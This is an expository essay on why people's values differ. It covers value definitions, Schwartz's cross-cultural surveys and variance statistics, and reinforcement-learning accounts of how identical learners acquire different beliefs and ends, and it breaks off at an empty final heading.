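# Why people's values differ, and whether a shared objective explains it

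## What is being explained, and what could a shared objective be?

Two people can grow up on the same street, in families with similar incomes and religions, and still care about different things. Suppose one of them, Joan, values loyalty. She turned down a better job to stay near her parents, and she thinks poorly of people who drop old friends. The other, Peter, values independence. He left home at eighteen, dislikes asking for help, and admires people who make up their own minds even when that leads to a quarrel with their families.

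Psychologists, biologists, economists and philosophers have tried to explain differences of this kind. Some look to experience, especially what rewarded or punished each person. Others look to genes, chance or the surrounding culture. A recurring suspicion is that the difference is shallower than it looks, because Joan and Peter have the same underlying objective. People mean at least four things by that, and they often mistake an argument for one for an argument for another, so we need some definitions to tell them apart.

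### What counts as a value

Researchers disagree about what a value is. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who has surveyed values in many countries, defines a value as a desirable goal that a person holds as a belief tied to feeling. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes these abstract goals from norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action or object. People use their values as standards for judging actions, policies and other people, mostly without noticing until two values conflict. Each person's values are ordered by importance.

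The ordering matters most for Joan and Peter. Both would probably agree that loyalty and independence are good, but they disagree about which should give way when the two conflict. In Schwartz's scheme, independence of thought and action falls under "openness to change", a group of values that conflicts with "conservation", the group concerned with order, self-restriction and preserving the past. Joan's attachment to her family's ways would fall at least partly under conservation.

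A value is also more general than a goal. In *Values, Psychology of*, Oyserman (2015) treats values as the reasons behind more specific goals. For example, someone might aim to pay off his mortgage early because he values independence. Oyserman adds that groups also have values, which are ideals their members share, and that groups may again differ in emphasis. The fact that Americans value liberty does not imply that other people value it less.

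AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner define values much more loosely. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they take values to be "shards", influences on decision-making that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. A value of this kind need not be abstract, and the person need not be able to name it. Joan's loyalty might be several separate tendencies, one that becomes active when her mother phones and another when someone criticises an absent friend. These tendencies may not add up to a single principle.

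*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) defines an outcome's value as a number for how desirable the outcome is in itself. The definition comes from dynamic programming, a method engineers use to model decisions, in which a decision-maker looks ahead along a branching tree of possible actions. This requires two kinds of knowledge. The "transition function" represents beliefs about what leads to what. For example, a child in the kitchen believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The "reward function" gives each outcome its value, say 10 for the chocolate and 0 for standing in the kitchen. If finding no chocolate counts as 0, opening the fridge has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, but this 9 is not a value in Rigoli and Lennon's sense, because the child wants to open the fridge only to get the chocolate.

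These definitions cover different things. A liking for chocolate counts as a value under Rigoli and Lennon's definition but hardly under Schwartz's. Someone who ranks independence first on a questionnaire may have few shards that favour it when they make a decision. A broad definition that covers all of these cases is that a value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting. This describes the person and leaves open whether the thing is worth pursuing or protecting.

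### Ends and means

Opening the fridge door is a means to an end, which is getting the chocolate. Philosophers distinguish between desires in the same way. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) defines a desire as instrumental if the person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. Any other desire is ultimate. A person can have several ultimate desires, and they can conflict.

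Suppose Joan became convinced that standing by her parents would not bring her affection, security or a good reputation. If her loyalty then faded, it had been a means to one of those things. If it stayed just as strong, loyalty is one of her ends. This test is hard to run in practice because people seldom lose all such beliefs at once.

The distinction matters because many apparent differences in values could be differences about means. Joan and Peter might both want security above all, but Joan expects it from family and Peter from savings. They would then disagree about facts. It is harder to explain how two people come to have different ends.

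People may first value some ends as means to other things. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, describes a hierarchy with built-in experiences at the bottom, such as food, pain and the esteem of others, and very general goals at the top. In this account, Alexander the Great first chooses conquest because it promises admiration and other basic satisfactions, then comes to pursue it as an end in itself. Rigoli's other examples are Anthony of Egypt, who withdrew to the desert to be closer to God, and Socrates, who devoted his life to argument. The three men have very different ends, but in Rigoli's theory those ends all develop from the same sort of basic experience. A learned end is one that began as something neutral and came to be valued through experience.

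### Reward and the prediction of reward

The theory of learning has its own vocabulary, and it clashes with the ordinary one. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can improve by trial and error, uses "reward" for a single number that reaches the learner at each moment and marks how good or bad that moment is. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to *Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to pleasure and pain. They use "value" for a prediction, namely the total reward that the learner can expect to collect from a given situation onwards:

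V(s) = the expected sum of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, starting from situation s

Here each r is a reward still to come. A long, dull train journey to visit a friend brings little reward itself, but its V is high because of what usually follows. The learner never receives V from the world, so it has to estimate V and keep revising the estimate with experience. "Estimated worth" is a safer name for this quantity than "value", because a forecast of reward differs from both an ideal such as loyalty and the desirability of an outcome in itself.

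"Reward function" is similarly ambiguous. Rigoli and Lennon use it for everything a person wants for its own sake, including learned ends. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how people could make brain-like AI safe, uses it only for the inborn part. In Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, structures deep in the brain. This innate reward function is the genetically built machinery that makes some outcomes rewarding or punishing before any learning. It may well reach beyond bodily needs, since Rigoli and Lennon count social and cognitive motives among the innate incentives, along with food, water, sexual partners and pain.

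A person's reinforcement history is the sequence of rewards and punishments they have experienced, together with what they were doing and thinking at the time. The definition includes actions and thoughts because a reward strengthens the particular ones that led up to it, a process called credit assignment. In CHAI's example, someone sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or the idea of telling a joke. Two people might learn different lessons from the same smile if one had been thinking about the visit and the other about the joke.

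A history like this is easy to invent for Joan and Peter. As a child, Joan got the warmest attention when she stood up for her brother, and Peter got it when he did something on his own. Both were born with the same liking for approval, but they ended up valuing different things. Experiments would have to show whether real values form this way.

### Four meanings of a shared objective

A *shared aim* would mean that everyone ultimately wants the same thing. The usual candidate is pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, wrote that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure. Psychological hedonism is the thesis that only pleasure and pain move us (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hedonism*). Preventing harm is another candidate. If there is a shared aim, loyalty and independence are both means to it, and Joan or Peter would give up either one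 once convinced that something else served the aim better.

A *shared reward system* would mean that the same innate reward function shaped everyone's values, whatever those values are now about. Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. Rigoli and Lennon take innate incentives to be the same across cultures, so acquired ones distinguish one people from another. If everyone shares a reward system, differences in values should come from differences in reinforcement history, and Joan would have had values close to Peter's if she had had his history. This depends on the reward function being the same in everyone. Innate reward could be the root of everyone's values and still vary somewhat from person to person, as Rigoli allows, in which case two people with identical histories could develop different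 values.

A *shared evolutionary cause* would mean that human motives exist because, in the past, they helped people who had them to pass on their genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that natural selection shaped the mind under ancestral conditions and could not adapt it in advance to modern ones. People's motives should therefore fit the recurring problems of ancestral life, even in settings where acting on those motives no longer leads to more descendants.

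The idea of a *shared utility formula* comes from economics, where a utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should trace differences in behaviour to prices and incomes. They interpret both very broadly. For example, a practised listener gets more out of an hour of music than a novice does, which they treat as a lower effective price for musical enjoyment. On this view, anyone in exactly Joan's circumstances, including her acquired skills, would choose as she does. This prediction rules out less if more things are counted as circumstances.

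### A common cause need not be a common aim

Only a shared aim requires Joan and Peter to ultimately want the same thing. The other three allow them to have different ultimate aims, because each concerns where preferences come from or how they vary with circumstances.

Garson makes the point by distinguishing two kinds of hedonism. *Inferential hedonism* is about the content of desires: people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. *Reinforcement hedonism* is about what sustains desires. An ultimate desire can be about anything, including another person's welfare, but it persists only because satisfying it, or imagining its satisfaction, is pleasant. On the inferential view, Joan is loyal as part of a plan to feel good. On the reinforcement view, she may care about her parents for their own sake, without any beliefs about pleasure,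 but her concern would soon have died out if it had never been associated with pleasure. Because imagined satisfaction can also sustain a desire, Garson can account for desires that are never fulfilled, such as a monk's lifelong and ultimate desire for sex.

Garson accepts reinforcement hedonism and rejects inferential hedonism. The claim that people share a reward system assumes less than either, since it does not require that pleasure do the reinforcing. Garson concedes that reinforcement hedonism would face a serious problem if pleasure and the strengthening of desires turned out to be separate effects of one cause, perhaps a dopamine signal in the brain. People could still share a reward system if that were so.

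Some of the confusion between cause and aim comes from the theory of learning. Sutton and Barto write that the learner's "sole objective" is to maximise total reward over the long run. They are defining an engineering problem, in which the reward signal is used to specify what the machine is supposed to achieve. If the same were true of people, a shared reward system would amount to a shared aim. But a person shaped by rewards is not necessarily trying to get reward, and whether people do try is a question about human psychology that can't be settled by definition.

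Tooby and Cosmides describe a parallel mistake in biology, which is to treat the "goal" of evolution as the goal of the organism. People make it because natural selection works by feedback and so looks a little like goal-seeking. A hungry man wants dinner because hunger kept his ancestors alive to reproduce, but he need not care about reproduction himself. People can make the same mistake with the utility formula, as Broome (1993) sets out formally in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Growing older, for example, may make someone prefer comfort to excitement without making that person want to be old.

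People can also share an aim without sharing a reward system. Joan and Peter could both want only pleasure but have been born with different sensitivities, so that company delights Joan and tires Peter. A common evolutionary origin does not guarantee identical reward functions either, because selection can leave a population with more than one inherited temperament.

### Explaining a value and endorsing it

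All four claims are descriptive. They concern what moves people and how they came to be that way, not which values are correct. Philosophers similarly distinguish psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain move people, from ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure has worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both views appear in the first two sentences of Bentham's best-known book, which may be one reason readers confuse them. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg draws the same distinction between the theory that human beings are incapable of putting anything before their own interests and the doctrine that they ought to pursue their own well-being.

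A complete account of how Joan came to value loyalty would therefore not settle whether she is right to value it as much as she does. Arguing that the account discredits or vindicates her loyalty would require another premise, about which origins make a value trustworthy. Agreement would not settle the matter either. If everyone wanted only pleasure, it would still make sense to ask whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting.

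## How much do people's values differ?

Joan and Peter are invented. To find out how much real people's values differ, researchers have to ask many people about the same list of values, and much of the research uses a list by Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) starts from three requirements that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate, and the survival of groups. Schwartz reasoned that people turn these requirements into goals they can talk about, and he derived ten types of value from the requirements.

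| Value | Its central goal | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
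| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

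The rows form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action often serves both. For example, helping a relative serves benevolence, and it also serves conformity because the family approves. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as openness to change and conservation do. Someone who pursues personal success, for example, will often have less time for people who need help. Schwartz treats the circle as continuous, so the boundaries between the ten types are partly chosen for convenience.

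Schwartz counts loyalty as a benevolence value, only two places from self-direction on the circle, but he puts honouring one's parents under conformity, on the far side. Peter's independence should therefore clash more with Joan's deference to her parents than with her loyalty to old friends.

### How the surveys work

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate 56 specific values, such as "social justice" or "obedient", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). People first pick their most and least important values, which gives them reference points for rating the rest. Schwartz's early evidence for the circle came from 25,863 people in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students.

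A later version, for the general public, replaces abstract words with short descriptions of a person. Respondents say how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale. The European Social Survey, a regular poll of representative national samples, includes 21 of these portraits. Some people give high answers to everything, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring the scores:

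centred score = average rating for one value − the person's average rating for all the portraits

Someone who averages 5 on self-direction and 4 overall gets +1. Someone who averages 5.5 on both gets 0, because they give self-direction no special priority.

The circular pattern is found widely, but it doesn't fit perfectly everywhere. Strack and Dobewall quote an earlier conclusion that it "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". They reanalysed surveys from 33 countries to separate the pattern from yes-saying, the tendency to agree with survey items regardless of their content.

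### How much depends on the country

The largest test of whether nations have different priorities used three sets of data, each with its own way of measuring values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed:

- Schwartz's original survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the portrait questionnaire, with representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
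- the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, with representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries

The researchers found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values showed the pattern one would expect if each culture had its own shared view of what matters.

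Researchers usually express the influence of country as a share of variance, where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share of variance in values that lies between countries would be 0% if every country had the same average, and 100% if countries differed but everyone within each country gave the same answer. Fischer and Schwartz's results put it at 2 to 12% on average, according to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. At 10%, two people from the same country typically differ only about 5% less than two people from different countries, since the typical gap varies with the square root of the variance (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

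Most people put benevolence, universalism and self-direction near the top and tradition and power near the bottom, as Hanel and colleagues note, so there is a good deal of agreement. Country accounts for only a small share of the remaining disagreement, which means most of it is between people from the same country. That share doesn't measure how large the differences are in total.

It is also unclear how high the share would have to be before we should call values "cultural". *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compares values with personality, because few people think culture determines personality. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language group accounted for 7 to 17% of the variance in values and 3 to 12% of the variance in personality traits. The difference was not statistically significant. However, estimates for personality vary between studies. *Personality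 traits across countries*, which used a different questionnaire and grouped people by country, found that country accounted for an average of only 1.8% of the variance in personality. Values would look rather more cultural compared with that figure.

Other ways of grouping people do not separate them much better. In *Human values and value instantiations*, Hanel (2016) compared groups by gender, age, education, income, nation and religious denomination, using data from 86,272 people on values, trust and moral attitudes. He converted the gap between two group averages into the proportion of answers the groups have in common. If *d* is the gap in standard deviations and both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, still leaves an overlap of 69%. The overlap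 in Hanel's data averaged above 90%.

So Joan and Peter's case is ordinary. Two people can share a country, a religion and an income bracket and still differ in their values about as much as strangers do. An explanation based only on culture or social class would leave most value differences unexplained.

### Some questions divide countries much more

Country accounts for more of the variance in people's answers on particular moral and religious issues. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated this share for 243 questions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Independent judges sorted questions into topics, and the average share was 31% for sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for both corruption and migration, and 9% for science and technology. The importance of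 family varied very little between countries. Religion was also an outlier in Fischer and Schwartz's data, where country accounted for about a quarter of the variance in how much people valued being devout.

Even for sexuality and religion, people differed more within countries than between them. The order of topics stayed much the same when Palikot and colleagues grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead of country. It changed more when they added a second survey with many more European respondents (the two sets of results correlated at 0.60), so the exact shares depend on which countries are in the sample.

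These results are compatible with Fischer and Schwartz's. A Brazilian and a Swede may give similar weight to caring for others and still disagree about divorce. How much values differ between countries depends on how specific the values are.

### Are countries moving apart?

According to Springer Nature Communities' *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, national averages have diverged since the 1980s on 27 of the 40 value questions asked in all seven waves of the World Values Survey. The spread has grown most on questions about tolerance and obedience, and it more than doubled on the acceptability of homosexuality.

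Australia and Pakistan, for example, have moved apart on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When they were first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said it was. In the most recent figures, 18% and 49% did. Much of the overall divergence between countries comes from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while many others changed little. The divergence has slowed since the early survey waves, and disagreement within countries has not generally increased.

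National cultures can look very stable even while the gaps between them widen. *Causes of Culture* (Schwartz, 2009) compared 21 countries at two times about seven years apart, on how far their people find meaning through belonging to a group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. But a correlation mostly tracks relative position. If three countries scored 3, 4 and 5 in one decade and 2, 4 and 6 in the next, the correlation would be perfect even though the distances between them had doubled.

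### Patience, risk and generosity

All of this evidence comes from what people say matters to them. The Global Preference Survey is more closely tied to behaviour, because the researchers selected its questions by testing them against experiments. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) used it in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* to measure six things in 80,000 people from 76 countries: patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the tendencies to repay kindness and to punish unkindness. Some of these are closer to dispositions than to values in Schwartz's sense, but they bear directly on the trade-offs a person will make.

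Preferences differed substantially between countries, and even more within them. VoxEU, an economics site, reports that the most patient populations were in Western Europe, Scandinavia and the English-speaking countries, and that people in sub-Saharan Africa were the most willing to take risks. Preferences also varied with age, gender and cognitive ability, and some of those relationships differed between countries. A survey question that predicted behaviour in an experiment may not work equally well everywhere. Still, the survey found the same broad pattern as Schwartz's questionnaires, so that pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of his questions.

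### What the measures can hide

People use rating scales differently, which could create false differences or conceal real ones. Besides yes-saying, ratings can depend on the reference group. A moderately devout woman in a very devout country may compare herself with her neighbours and give a low rating, while an equally devout woman in a secular country gives a high one. That would make the two countries look more alike than they are. Fischer and Schwartz tested for reference-group effects and response styles and ruled them out as explanations of their results.

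Random error is harder to dismiss. A person's answers depend partly on mood, haste and misreading, and all of that counts as variance within countries. If the country share is 10% and half of the variance within countries is noise, removing the noise would raise the share to 10 ÷ (10 + 45), or about 18%. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, in *On “Nationology”*, argue that a small country share is no reason to doubt national culture, because averaging over many people cancels the noise and leaves the nation's central tendency, which in their view is what "culture" means. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat the comparison of societies and the study of individual minds as two traditions with different goals. This seems a good defence of comparing nations, but it does not make Joan's nationality a good guide to what she values.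 The noise does suggest that surveys overstate how much she and her compatriots differ.

People can also agree on an abstract value but disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Hanel looked at European Social Survey data from 31 countries, including Turkey. Turkish respondents endorsed equal treatment and equal opportunities almost exactly as strongly as respondents elsewhere (*d* = 0.05), but were much more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce (*d* = 1.24). By the overlap formula, the two groups had about 98% of answers in common on equality and 54% on jobs. Within Turkey, people who rated equality more highly were even slightly more likely to accept the statement about jobs. Hanel interprets this to mean that Turkish respondents do not connect equality with gender in the same way, though some of that weak correlation could come from a tendency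 to agree with statements regardless of their content.

Hanel and colleagues searched for such gaps more systematically by giving students in Brazil and Britain 137 examples of behaviour and asking which value each one promoted. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British students chose freedom, while 1% of the Brazilians did and 84% chose self-discipline. Only five differences were that large. When students in Brazil, India and Britain gave their own examples, the answers varied mostly within each country, and few examples occurred to even half the students in any country. The Turkish case is therefore probably not typical of values in general. People who use the same word for a value may have different things in mind even if they grew up in the same place.

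Finally, two people can rank their values identically and still make opposite choices. Suppose Joan and her cousin both put loyalty first and independence second, and each is offered a better job far from home. By staying, each would gain 3 units of loyalty and lose 5 units of independence. If Joan gives loyalty a weight of 2 and independence a weight of 1, staying comes out ahead (3 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 1), and she turns down the job. If her cousin's weights are 3 and 2, staying comes out behind (3 × 3 − 5 × 2 = −1), and the cousin takes it. People rarely do this arithmetic, and Schwartz chose ratings over rankings partly because he thought people seldom weigh their values so precisely. But a rating of 6 for loyalty and 5 for independence doesn't measure how much of one a person would sacrifice for the other.

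## How can the same reward system produce different values?

Surveys can show that people from the same town disagree about what matters, but not how they came to disagree. Experience is an obvious possible explanation. To see how much it could explain on its own, suppose that Joan and Peter were born with the same reward function and the same way of learning from rewards.

### The update rule

Many models of learning revise an estimate after each reward with one simple rule:

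V ← V + α(r − V)

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) gives the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a common model of how animals learn that a cue predicts food, as V ← V + α(r − V). V is the estimated worth of an option, r is the reward that has just arrived, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive when things went better than expected. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects.

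Suppose Peter, as a boy, asks a neighbour for help. He expects nothing in particular (V = 0) and gets a reward of 10. If α is 0.1, his V for asking rises to 1. A second reward of 10 raises it to 1.9, and more of them would bring it closer to 10. If asking brought a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, V would eventually fluctuate around 5.

This rule can give identical learners different values if they meet the same outcomes in a different order. Suppose α is 0.5, and Joan and Peter both start from V = 0. Joan gets −6 and then +10, so her V falls to −3 and then rises to 3.5. Peter gets +10 and then −6, so his V rises to 5 and then falls to −0.5. Because the rule gives the most weight to the latest outcome, Joan now expects asking to go well, and Peter expects it to go slightly badly.

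A learner can remove this effect of order by setting α to 1/n at the nth reward, which turns V into a plain average. Joan and Peter would then agree on +2. But the average can still mislead someone who chooses which experiences to have.

### The sampling trap

Suppose that asking for help gives a reward of +10 or −6 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = +2. Managing alone always gives 0. A thousand identical learners begin by asking for help. Each keeps a running average of its rewards and permanently stops asking once that average falls below zero.

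About 500 of them get −6 on the first try and stop, with an estimate of −6 for something worth +2. About 125 more get +10 and then −6 twice. Their average is now (10 − 6 − 6) ÷ 3, or about −0.67, so they stop too. Others stop later, in smaller and smaller numbers. In the long run, about 720 of the thousand stop, and the other 280 keep asking until their averages settle at +2.

Asking is the better choice for all of these learners, but they come to differ because experience corrects only some mistakes. Someone who overestimates asking keeps doing it and discovers the error, while someone who underestimates it stops and never finds out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards won't jump even on a cold one, as Fujikawa recalls in *On the relative importance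 of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March argued that an apparent dislike of risk or resistance to change may be a by-product of learning instead of a trait.

Learners can come to undervalue an option even if they only try it less after a bad start, rather than giving it up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considers learners who try an option twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's outcomes follow a bell curve centered on 0. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, because ten new outcomes dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the final estimates are too low on average, and about 59% of them are negative.

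Better statistics would help only in part. A Bayesian learner starts from sensible expectations and gives each piece of evidence its proper weight, so it takes into account that a bad impression may rest on very few outcomes. Denrell proves that the estimates of many such learners are right on average. But if they sample more after a promising start, and both the outcomes and the learners' initial expectations follow bell curves, most of them still end up with an estimate that is too low, while a minority with high estimates balances the average.

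According to Denrell and March, the bias weakens when learners adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory. Suppose a hopeful learner starts at V = 5 and gets a reward of −6. With α at 0.5, V drops to −0.5 and the learner leaves. With α at 0.1, V drops only to 3.9 and the learner tries again. But slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Traps in the laboratory

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) describes a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) adapted one of that paper's experiments so that children could do it too. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time. Each block was spotted or striped, in black or white. Players earned one star if they put a "zaff" on a machine and lost two if they put any other block on it. If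 they put a block away instead, their stars didn't change and they didn't find out whether it was a zaff.

Three of the four kinds of block were good, and these were called zaffs. If the bad kind was white with stripes, a player who met it early might conclude that all striped blocks were bad, avoid the black striped ones, and never discover the mistake. Of 42 adults, 10% learned the correct rule and 69% learned an oversimplified one of this sort. Of 64 children aged four to seven, 70% learned the correct rule.

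That comparison makes the children look better than they were, because Liquin and Gopnik had excluded 31 other children whose answers did not fit the evidence they had seen. But children again explored more and learned better than adults in a follow-up that treated both ages alike. In a final experiment, each age group learned like the other when given the kind of evidence the other tends to generate.

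The final experiment is the most relevant to Joan and Peter. Adults and four-year-olds differ in many ways, yet they drew similar conclusions from similar evidence, which suggests that their beliefs had differed mainly because they had tried different things. However, exploring did not bring the children more rewards in the short run. In the first comparison, the children, who played for stickers, finished with an average of 9.4, and the adults, who played for stars, finished with 9.6. The game also differs from the example of asking for help. Each kind of block always gave the same result, so players fell into the trap by generalising too far, rather than through bad luck like the learners who stopped asking for help.

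Other people can sometimes help a learner overcome a bias. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022), Toyokawa and Gaissmaier had 185 people choose repeatedly between safer and riskier options alone, and 400 people do so in groups of two to eight. Many individuals tended to avoid risks that were worth taking. The influence of the group made people more willing to take them, although copying might have been expected to reinforce such a common bias.

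### When the differences wash out

Identical learners will not always stay apart. Q-learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, applies a version of the update rule to every action in every situation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated worth of taking action a in situation s. The square brackets again contain a prediction error. To calculate it, the learner multiplies the estimated worth of the best action a′ in the next situation, s′, by γ (gamma), adds the reward r, and subtracts the old estimate. Because γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

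A well-known theorem gives conditions under which these estimates converge on the true worth of every action, whatever they were to begin with:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, the rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and the environment keeps following the same rules.
- The learner goes on trying every action in every situation, without end.
- The learning rate shrinks, slowly enough for the learner to recover from any bad start but fast enough for chance fluctuations to die out. (Formally, the learning rates add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number, as with α = 1/n.)

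If all thousand learners had kept asking for help, they would all have settled at +2, and their early luck would have had no lasting effect. So identical learners in the same environment can differ permanently only if they break one of these conditions, most obviously by no longer exploring.

People's lives often don't meet these conditions. People stop doing things that went badly, and some choices come only once. Peter left home at eighteen and can't repeatedly try staying to learn how it would have gone. Leaving also changed which situations he met next. Even with endless time, Joan and Peter would agree only if their environments matched. If her relatives are generous and his are not, asking for help might actually be worth +2 to her and −2 to him, and more experience would move their estimates apart.

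### Different values or different beliefs?

So far the learners differ only in V, which is a forecast. All of them would enjoy the +10 and dislike the −6. Those who had stopped asking would have a reason to start again if they saw a reliable record of how asking usually turns out. The sampling trap alone therefore changes the learners' beliefs about payoffs but leaves their ends the same. An observer could easily mistake this difference in beliefs for a difference in ends. For example, Peter, who never asks for help and says he is better off without it, might well rate independence highly on a questionnaire.

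The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because learners also have to find out how much they like things. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. The full rats pressed the lever as often as the hungry ones while it delivered nothing, but soon stopped once it delivered food again. They had eaten this food only when hungry, and had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it was now worth little to them.

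So how much a person values an outcome in itself can also depend on an estimate, which may be out of date. Peter might dislike depending on people, apart from its consequences, and still be wrong about how it would feel now.

### How a means becomes an end

Experience can give people different ends only if something neutral can become desirable in itself. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of conditioned reinforcement in rats. In a typical experiment, researchers repeatedly show a rat a visual cue and then give it food. Later they provide a lever that produces the cue but no food, and the rat keeps pressing it. This result alone proves little, since the rat may be pressing because it expects food.

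Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues tested that explanation in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (2005). They first taught rats that the cue came before sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and puts them off whatever food came with it. If the rats had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar water, they should have lost interest in the cue, but they still worked for it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. It had acquired a "cached" value, a stored number that does not depend on what the cue currently leads to.

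Something seems to become an end only if it is paired with a reward. Knowing that it leads to one is apparently not enough. *Preconditioned cues have no value* compared a "preconditioned" cue with cues that animals had learned to associate with reward, either directly or through another cue. Animals meet a preconditioned cue alongside another neutral cue before the second one comes to signal reward, so they can connect the first to reward only by inference. The preconditioned cue had no value of its own.

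A sceptic could reply that the rats in the sugar-water experiment were relying on an old forecast: they had stored "this cue is good" and had not yet had a chance to revise it. Rigoli considers a similar objection, that stored values by definition do not belong among an animal's ends. He calls it too strict, because nobody could learn a new end unless stored value could become desirability. That seems right, but it makes the difference between a learned end and an old forecast partly a matter of how long each lasts.

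Animals gradually stop working for a cue if they keep meeting it without any reward. Simpler conditioned responses, such as salivating at a cue, also fade when the reward stops, but they can return in a new place or after some time has passed, so the learning was not entirely lost. Researchers have not established whether the same is true of learned ends. Rigoli points out that people largely keep the ethical values they acquired in childhood and adolescence, which is consistent with learned ends persisting but could have other explanations.

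Value may also depend less on the original reward the more steps separate the two. Rigoli cites an experiment in which animals learned that a light signalled food, and then that a tone signalled the light. When the researchers devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. These were conditioned responses, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work for the tone. If they would, goals several steps removed from food or approval might be least affected when the food or approval stops.

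Neutral things can acquire value from rewards or punishments, and from the absence of either. Rigoli describes these four combinations, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| A neutral thing goes with | It becomes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Desirable | Rats work for a cue even after researchers have spoiled the food |
| A punishment | Undesirable | Rats avoid a lever that produces a cue they associate with electric shock |
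| The absence of an expected punishment | Desirable | Animals prefer options that produce a safety signal, though perhaps only as a sign of safety |
| The absence of an expected reward | Undesirable | In one study, pigeons avoided a signal they associated with no food |

The third row suggests another history for Peter. If his parents quarrelled whenever the family was together, being alone would have meant that no quarrel was coming, and he might have grown to like solitude for its own sake.

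Conditioned reinforcement could also make the effects of a sampling trap last longer. Suppose Peter asks for help twice as a child, gets a humiliating answer both times and stops asking. From then on, most of the good things that happen to him happen while he is managing alone, so managing alone is repeatedly paired with reward. He might become attached to independence, and stay attached even after learning that his belief about the payoffs of asking for help was mistaken. This is a conjecture, but there is some evidence for each mechanism it relies on.

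### Taking over other people's ends

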